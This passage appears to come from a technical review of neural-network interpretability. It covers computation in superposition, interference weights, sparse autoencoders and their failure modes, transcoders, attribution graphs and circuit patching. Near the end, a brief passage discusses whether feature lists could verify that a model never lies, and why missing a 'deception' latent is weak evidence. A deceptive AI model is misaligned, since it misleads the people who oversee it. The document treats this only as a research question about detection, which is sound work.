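With two active inputs, any cut-off between 0.5 and 1 gives the right answer for all six pairs. With three active inputs, the pairs that include x4 have a reading of 1, although x4 is inactive. A true pair also has a reading of 1 when only two inputs are active, so no single cut-off works in both cases.

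Larger layers can reduce these errors. Suppose each neuron reads each input with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 neurons, about ten then read both x1 and x2. If x1 and x3 are active and x2 is not, only those of the ten that also read x3 will fire. On average this is one neuron, so averaging the ten outputs gives about 0.1 for x1 AND x2. Any one of the ten neurons alone would have a one in ten chance of giving a complete false positive, while the error in the average is usually small.

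Averaging helps only if the inputs are sparse, because each additional active input adds about 0.1 to the reading. With x1 and ten unrelated inputs active, the reading for x1 AND x2 reaches about 1 even though x2 is inactive. The error is much smaller when neither x1 nor x2 is active, because a neuron then adds to the error only if it receives two other active inputs.

This calculation hardly depends on the total number of inputs, so the same 1,000 neurons could serve 100 inputs or 1,000. The layer still has to grow slowly with the number of inputs, because with more pairs, a few will by chance have no neuron that reads both members. With 1,000 inputs, this would happen to about 20 of the 499,500 pairs.

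### How many neurons are enough

Hänni and colleagues prove theorems based on this idea. They fix the number of inputs that may be active at once and require a linear readout to come within ε of the correct answer for every pair of inputs. According to their abstract, about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, can compute all pairwise ANDs of m features, even when the features are themselves in superposition.

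The theorems in the body of the paper cover several cases. If each input has its own axis, the number of neurons need only grow as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to recover them approximately before combining them, which raises the requirement to about √m. The exponent 2/3 comes from networks that compute many successive layers of logic gates. Errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that clean up the result. The cleanup works for up to about d^1.5 features in d neurons, so about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for m features. For a million features, this is 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that its proof is only a sketch.

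The logarithmic factor can be large in practice. The theorem for inputs with their own axes requires a width of the order of (log m)⁸/ε² for m inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that the numerator is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, and a tolerance ε of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. The result is about five times the number of pairs, so at this size the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network can use fewer than one neuron per pair. The theorem describes how the required width grows as the number of inputs becomes very large.

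### How many neurons are necessary

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove limits in the other direction. They consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, given the right parameters. Different lists need different parameters. Even if the pairs are known and only their order varies, there are m′! possible lists, so specifying a list of 1,000 outputs takes about 8,500 bits.

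In general, the parameters must contain on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the number of parameters must be of the same order. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so a network with a fixed number of such layers needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, which is about 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants. By contrast, the number of sparse features that a layer can merely store may grow exponentially with its width.

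The lower bound holds even if only two inputs are ever active and the network errs on a fixed fraction (less than half) of the relevant inputs. Adler and Shavit construct a network whose size comes close to this bound. It computes any such list exactly with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, and its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

Hänni and colleagues need only about √m neurons to compute all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is fewer than these results would require. For a million inputs that is 1,000 neurons, whereas the square root of the number of pairs is about 700,000. They can use fewer because they always compute the same list of pairs, so their parameters don't have to specify which list it is. The ceiling of n²/log n therefore applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a family, while a network that performs a single task may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues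 add that a fair comparison would also have to count the resources each construction uses for encoding and readout. None of these theorems shows which solution a trained network will find.

### What small trained networks do

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 neurons so that a linear readout could recover all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. In the trained layer, every neuron was connected to every input, unlike in the sparse construction. Each connection had one of two weights, typically around 0.1 and −0.25.

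For any given pair, the neurons fall into four classes, according to which of the two weights each input has. With a bias of 0.05, a neuron with two positive weights outputs 0.25 when both inputs are active, and neurons in the other classes output 0. When only one input is active, a neuron outputs 0.15 if its weight for that input is positive and 0 if it is negative. The readout adds the two classes whose weights match, subtracts the two whose weights differ, and multiplies by four:

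- both active: 4 × (0.25 + 0 − 0 − 0) = 1
- one active: 4 × (0.15 + 0 − 0.15 − 0) = 0
- neither active: 4 × (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0

Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Newgas found no separate neurons for separate pairs, even when the layer had as many neurons as there were pairs. This solution also depends on sparsity. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as 0.4 × (x1 + x2), which gives 0.4 when only one of the two inputs is present.

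A similar readout works even for an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, one can read the AND of any two inputs from it by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights on those inputs have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the rest. Detecting "French and about law" in a network's activations with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses this combination.

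In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found a different arrangement in small networks trained on Boolean formulas. These networks compute along channels, and each channel is a group of neurons that carries a particular feature. The channels share neurons and interfere with each other, but Adler and colleagues could identify them from the signs of the weights. Adler and Shavit had used similar channels in their construction to handle inputs that each affect only a few outputs. Together, these experiments show that training on artificial logical tasks can produce both dense and channel-like sharing.

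### The compressed-computation dispute

Another effect can be mistaken for computation in superposition. Braun and others built a model that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It was trained to return ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The average squared error is 1/6 when an ignored input is present, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained model had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

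Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The model first spread its 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions, along random and nearly perpendicular directions. A residual connection then carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

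ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The neurons could therefore reduce the loss by fitting Mx, without computing any additional ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by varying M. When they set it to zero, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared for sparse inputs, and as they increased the mixing from zero, the advantage grew, up to a point. When they took a model trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. The mechanism is not fully known, since a solution built by hand from M alone beat the obvious one but did not match the trained model.

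Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. If the error is 0 on half the functions and 1 on the other half, the average square and the average fourth power are both 0.5. An error of 0.75 on every function raises the average square to 0.56 but lowers the average fourth power to 0.32.

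Each input in the new network activates a group of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. Two groups share a little over half a neuron on average. To test whether the groups identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed one input's activations on another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second input's. The ignore-half solution has about 28 times the trained network's loss.

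This is good evidence that the modified network computes in superposition. However, its outputs are consistently too small, because shrinking them reduces leakage into inactive outputs. The result also depends on the choice of loss, so it does not restore the claim about the original model.

### Weights that connect unrelated features

Even if researchers had found all the right features in a network, superposition would still make it hard to read the network's circuits from the weights between those features. Two features rarely have a weight of their own. The strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, is the product of the matrices along the path between them.

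In the toy model of storage, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and each feature should connect only to itself. But in the pentagon of five unit-length directions, each feature also connects to its two neighbours with a weight of 0.31 and to the other two with a weight of −0.81. Twenty of the 25 virtual weights are nonzero only because the directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

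A weight of −0.81 is nearly as strong as the useful weight of 1, so a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is useful. Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model to imitate a known set of connections among 128 features using only 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so removing the small ones would not have separated the two kinds. Olah and colleagues describe the note's results as preliminary.

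*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from a current token to a possible next token. All of them pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream, and only about 2.1 million parameters determine them, so training cannot set each connection separately.

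One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight usually has little effect, because other paths through the network strongly lower the score of "utions", but whenever it changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Each of the three main paths scores a different token highest: "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP block. All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

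Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities and, for a sample of weights, whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. The weights with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful. Large weights were sometimes helpful too, as in a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights connected it to parts of Chinese characters. In another feature, which fires on line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from the position in the text. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled.

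The model remains complex after interference weights are removed. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But there were originally 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model, and roughly half of those sampled were at least slightly helpful. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description.

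### A larger group or the whole network

For a single output such as x1 AND x2, a larger local account may be enough. In the sparse construction, it would consist of a list of the ten or so neurons that read both inputs and a note that the readout averages them. This account can be tested by ablating all ten neurons, which should abolish x1 AND x2 but remove only about one of the ten neurons for x1 AND x3. In Newgas's network, the entire layer computes each output, but the account is still short because the neurons fall into four classes.

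Such an account describes how the layer computes the output, but not why the answer is usually right. That depends partly on how many unrelated inputs are active, since enough of them can produce the same reading as a true AND. It also depends on how the groups of neurons for all the other outputs overlap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built simplified networks with new groups of neurons in place of the learned ones. When they kept the overlaps small and used every neuron equally often, the loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, about the same as for a simplified network with the learned groups (1.13 times). With randomly chosen groups, it was 1.9 times. The loss therefore depended much more on how the groups were arranged as a whole than on which neurons served a particular input.

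Interference weights are a stronger reason to look beyond the group, because they affect which connections the explanation should include. A researcher who drew the circuit for "IN" from its largest weight would include "utions". To discover that this connection isn't useful, the researcher would need to know which tokens follow "IN" in the data and what the other paths contribute.

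## Splitting shared units into features

The experimenters who built the toy models knew every feature in advance and could read its direction from the weights. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions. Shi and colleagues sort the methods into four families: probes for features named in advance, sparse dictionaries learned from unlabelled activations, replacements for a layer's computation, and decompositions of the weights. Most attempts to split shared units start with a sparse dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder.

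### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. They run the network under study on a large body of text, record the activations x of one layer at each token, and train the autoencoder to reproduce x from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number is the activation of one of the autoencoder's hidden units, called latents. A latent is only a candidate feature, because it may not correspond to anything the network represents. The network may also have features that no latent corresponds to.

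Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use an encoder, a decoder and a loss that can be written as

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)
x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i |d_i|

The encoder compares x with a direction e_i for each latent and sets negative results to zero. The decoder adds up the directions d_i of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation f_i, to give the reconstruction x̂. The latents are overcomplete, meaning that they outnumber the dimensions of x. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity term, and λ sets the balance between them. The sparsity term includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving f_i and doubling d_i. Some newer versions drop the penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k strongest latents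 on each input.

Take the neuron that stores two features as opposites, so that its activation h is the strength of the first minus the strength of the second. Two latents can separate them:

f₁ = ReLU(h), with d₁ = 1
f₂ = ReLU(−h), with d₂ = −1

When only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the latents are 0.8 and 0, the same as the toy model's output. When only the second feature is present, only the second latent is active. The reconstruction is exact in both cases.

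The sparsity term favors the latents that match the features over others that also reconstruct h exactly. For example, the latents ReLU(h + 1) and ReLU(1 − h), with decoder directions 0.5 and −0.5, reproduce every h between −1 and 1. But for h = 0.8 their activations are 1.8 and 0.2, so both fire although only one feature is present. Their sparsity term (before multiplication by λ) is always 1, whereas that of the separating latents is 0.8 here and never more than 1.

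When both features are present, the latents shrink one and lose the other, just as the toy model's output does. But the reconstruction of h is still exact, so the error can't be detected from the loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through a harder case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 are recovered as 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper proves that the best autoencoder recovers the true features as the probability that each is absent approaches 1, and that it generally fails otherwise. The proof leaves out the sparsity penalty and assumes that no two directions overlap positively.

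After training, researchers describe each latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly, as they do for other units. Templeton and colleagues then tested, for several latents, whether the described concept was present when the latent fired and whether the latent affected the model's behaviour. For the first test, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the concept on a scale from 0 to 3, for weak activations as well as strong ones. For the second, they changed the latent's activation and observed what the model wrote. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

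In 2023 a group at Anthropic applied the method to a transformer with a single layer. Eight months later the same group applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. But in a sample of ten million tokens, 65 per cent of the latents in the largest autoencoder never fired, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. The increase from 4 to 34 million latents only roughly quadrupled the number that fired. Templeton and colleagues also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computations.

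### Latents compared with the neurons they replace

If latents are better parts than neurons, they should respond to fewer unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when the autoencoder was as wide as the layer, about 90 per cent of its latents scored as more monosemantic than the original neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared latents and neurons in more detail, using two language models and five sets of labelled text.

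For each concept, they picked the 80 units with the highest average activation and measured how far these groups coincided. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the overlap was about 38 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 18 per cent in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. This measure is crude, because a unit that is weakly active on nouns and strongly active on verbs may count as shared even though its activation distinguishes the two. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of a unit's activations under each of k concepts:

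separability = √( (H(average distribution) − average H(each distribution)) / log₂ k )

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the original model, 0.621 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with 65,000. For texts labelled by emotion, the larger autoencoder raised the average less, from 0.322 to 0.446.

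Some of this advantage may come from how the comparison works. A unit scores 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, which is easier for a latent that rarely fires. The "neurons" that the latents are compared with are components of a hidden state, not neurons inside an MLP block. If that hidden state is the residual stream, a rotation alone could have mixed them.

The editing experiments are harder to dismiss. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while preserving the others, and scored each attempt by the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the rest. Their own method, which reduces each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, worked better on latents than on the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. On the encyclopaedia entries, for instance, the score rose from 0.113 to 0.399. But when they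 set the relevant activations to zero instead, latents did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Zeroing should have worked well if each latent stood for a single concept. Latents are thus more specific than the units they replace, but many still respond to several concepts.

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), Härle, Friedrich and colleagues also found that autoencoders isolate features incompletely. Using labelled concepts during training gave them cleaner latents and better control of the model's output. This helps with toxic language or a known writing style, but someone has to think of the concept first.

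### Replacing a layer's computation

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network and leaves out how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder is trained to imitate the transformation. It receives the input of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each transcoder latent reads one direction from the block's input and writes another to the block's output. The transcoder splits the several functions of an MLP neuron among its latents, so the neuron no longer appears in the description.

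Researchers can then trace a prediction from latent to latent in an attribution graph. They run the model on one prompt and replace each MLP block with its transcoder plus an error term, the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's prediction. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, this local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms differ between prompts. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the activations' normalisation factors, which makes the path between any two latents linear.

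The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the score of the predicted token. In the formula given in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t), where w(s → t) = e_t · (J d_s)

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s is the direction it writes, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J carries a change at the source through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream to the target. If a_s is 2 and w is 0.3, the source adds 0.6 to what the target receives before its non-linear function. A graph can have a huge number of nodes, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential latents. For the same reason, researchers often remove the weaker nodes and edges before examining the graph.

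The error terms guarantee an exact match on the prompt, so the match is little evidence of how well the transcoders work. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. According to Barez and colleagues, when these latents completely replace the model's activations, without error terms, the model's most likely next token agrees with the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

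Another check is how much of a graph depends on the error terms. Two common scores measure this. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and latents, and the replacement score is the share of complete paths from input to output that avoid error terms. In a test on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for its best transcoder. A gap of this size is expected because errors accumulate along a path. If 90 per cent of the input were error-free at each of five steps, 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, would be error-free at the end.

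Each graph also covers very little. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator. There, each graph explains only one latent at one layer, position and generation step, not a whole image. Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

### Split and absorbed features

The number of latents affects how finely an autoencoder divides features. In feature splitting, a small autoencoder may have one latent for words that begin with S, while a larger one has several, each for some of these words. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to represent a general property fails to fire on certain examples because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with L might fire on most such words but not on "lion", which has its own latent.

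The sparsity term can cause this. Suppose the network represents "begins with L" and "lion" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at full strength on the word "lion". Two latents that match these directions would both fire, and their penalties would add to 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss if it uses this combined latent for "lion" and keeps the L latent for other words that begin with L. Training a TopK autoencoder favors the combined latent for a similar reason, because it takes one of the k places instead of two.

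*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures both effects with the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. In the procedure as *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, a linear probe finds the direction for a letter, and a second probe, limited to a few latents, selects those that best detect it. The test for absorption counts the cases in which the selected latents miss the letter. A letter counts as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases that are detected, and a perfect score is 1. In a large collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, *A is for Absorption* found none that matched the linear probe. Tuning the settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. In a case study, the absorbing latent also carried the letter's causal effect, so ablating the L latent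 to remove the network's knowledge of first letters would have missed some words.

Absorption is mainly a fault of the method. The probe shows that the information is available along a single direction, but the autoencoder's training objective favors splitting it up.

Splitting is a harder case. If a network represents three languages and four topics separately, it has seven features, but the penalty favours twelve latents, one for each combination, for the same reason it favours the "lion" latent. The error would again come from the training objective. But if a network distinguishes thirty breeds of dog, it may be equally correct to describe it as having one dog feature with thirty variants or thirty similar features, as with the left-facing and right-facing dog heads. If so, the network has no single correct list of features for a split to distort.

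### Different latents from different seeds

If an autoencoder discovers a fixed list of features, the random seed that sets its initial weights should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, with different seeds. They matched the latents of the two autoencoders to make their directions as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, a small open language model, 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 latents, only 30 per cent were. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them appeared in no other, although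 many of these had good descriptions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They used a more lenient matching rule, counting a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction alone had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent there. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With much longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

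Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often. Unstable latents also respond more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. These results are reassuring for anyone who uses autoencoders to find a model's most important features.

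But together, the unstable latents span nearly the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions change, so they are not simply noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run, while the twenty did so only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders reliably found the plane but divided it into different directions each time.

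In this artificial example the twenty features were real, so the failure to find them counts against the method. A trained network, however, may have subspaces with no privileged directions. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, every pair of axes in the plane describes the circle equally well, so there is no correct list of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

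The training objective also affects how many latents are unstable. In an autoencoder with an ordinary ReLU and a sparsity penalty, only 0.3 per cent were unstable, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK with about the same number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and training briefly from there.

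### Activity that the latents leave out

Even a good autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found more structure in this remainder than one might expect if it consisted of rare features for which there were too few latents. A linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly have trouble with the same passages of text as smaller ones.

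If the only problem were that the list was too short, a longer one should eventually have helped with those passages. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part of the error that no linear function predicts may be different in kind from the rest. Choosing the active latents more carefully on each input reduced this part only very slightly, and using information from autoencoders in earlier layers reduced it somewhat more. The remainder might contain things that the network does not represent as sparse directions, which would count against the assumption of a list, or ordinary features that current training methods fail to find. These experiments do not show which.

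### Autoencoders held near random initialisation

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that autoencoders can miss ordinary features. The researchers built artificial 100-dimensional activations from a list of 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, one for each feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The method was at fault, because the list of features was fixed and each autoencoder had enough latents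 to represent them all. The results also show that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance even when most of its latents are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual tests on real models would notice. In Gemma-2-2B they trained ordinary autoencoders and others whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They report these scores for the two kinds:

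| Test | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, the experimenters might transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

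The restriction behind these numbers is milder than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to its starting point. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity of about 0.02, that leaves room for a lot of learning. The encoder can also learn when each latent should fire. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score in another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Only concept detection was unaffected (0.70 for both kinds at one setting), but with more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

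These findings mainly cast doubt on the tests used to evaluate autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of evaluation rather than a verdict on the method. Reproducibility may be a better test for distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The automatic descriptions could still score well, but most of the stable latents disappeared.

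### Is there a list to find?

The hope of listing all of a network's features rests on a claim that critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the monosemanticity assumption, that people can interpret each feature in isolation, with the claim that the network represents everything it works with along some direction. If both are true, a large enough list of features would describe the network completely. The weaker claim that networks represent many things along directions has plenty of support, and the failures above don't seriously threaten it.

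The critics' first objection is that concepts have no natural level of detail. An autoencoder with one latent for every token in its training data could reconstruct all the activations and explain nothing, so adding features does not always improve an explanation. The evidence on splitting supports this objection, but only in cases like the dog breeds, where the training objective does not cause the splitting.

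Second, some variables make sense only as steps in a procedure. A network that adds numbers may keep track of a carried digit, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Someone who did not know that the network was adding column by column would see nothing in common among the sums that activate this variable. The variable could still lie along a direction, so this example contradicts only the claim that features make sense in isolation. The same is true of a latent that seems to represent whether a noun is singular or plural in one circuit but fires most strongly on something more specific, because its role depends on what uses it.

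The most fundamental objection is that a system may have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations may choose a move because of what it finds two hundred positions later, and the reason need not be stored in any single part of the program. If a language model has dispositions of this kind, no list of directions will include them. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for any particular behaviour of a language model, so the objection is a reason to be cautious about calling a list complete, but it isn't evidence against any feature on the list.

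Defenders of autoencoders can concede most of this. Paulo and Belrose conclude from their own results that a set of latents is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. If a latent predicts when a model will mention a bridge, and changing it makes the model mention the bridge more often, then the latent is useful even if another seed would have produced a different one.

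This reply is convincing for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents a particular falsehood needs only one latent that detects it and passes an intervention test. But Paulo and Belrose also describe a more ambitious hope of listing every feature and checking that a model will never lie. That check requires a complete list. Failing to find a latent for deception in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no such feature if a third of that autoencoder's latents are missing from eight others and autoencoders tend to miss the rarest features.

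If the pragmatic reply makes usefulness the only standard, it also implies that an autoencoder held near its random starting point is as good as a fully trained one for editing facts, because it scores just as well. A pragmatist can accept this, but can no longer cite successful edits as evidence that the latents match the network's own variables.

### What a list of features explains

If an autoencoder trained on the layer of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 produced separate latents for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, it would give a good answer to what the neuron responds to. The decoder directions would show how strongly each latent contributes to the neuron, and the unexplained remainder would show how much of its activity the three latents leave out. It would still be necessary to check for absorption, for instance by testing whether the cat-face latent fails to activate on a breed that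 has its own latent.

The list would not show which later units use the car signal. Finding them requires transcoders or some other account of the connections, and an attribution graph shows them for only one image at a time. The list also would not explain why cats and cars share a neuron. The autoencoder takes only the finished activations as input, and it could produce the same latents whether the layer had too few neurons or the overlap was an accident of training.

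The list is more useful than the neuron to an engineer who wants to remove the car response and keep the cat response, because it offers a direction to remove instead of a whole unit. Experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that the engineer should weaken the car latent selectively. If the latent also fires on some cats, setting it to zero could do as much damage as ablating the neuron.

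## Tracing shared units through circuits

Researchers identify the units that serve a task by looking for circuits, mostly with automatic methods that score every part of a network for its effect on the task. Such a circuit is usually based on many prompts, unlike an attribution graph. The parts are often the network's own attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons, so researchers can compare the circuits for different tasks to see which units they share.

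### How researchers find a circuit

The usual procedure starts with pairs of inputs. For one of its six tasks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives a language model the prompt "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the right answer is "Frodo". A corrupted version swaps the roles of the two names, so the right answer becomes "Bilbo". Because the two inputs are otherwise alike, a part of the model that behaves differently on them probably helps to choose the name. A part that behaves identically on both gets no credit, even if the model needs it to process English.

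The experimenter then runs the model on both inputs, stores all the activations, and runs it again while patching one part. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two directions of patching. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary, and patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Each part needs its own run on each example, so testing the 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 examples would take 234,000 patched runs. Testing its 239,616 MLP neurons on the same examples would take about 240 million.

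Edge attribution patching avoids this cost by estimating the effect of each patch:

score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the part's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how fast L changes with a, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all parts.

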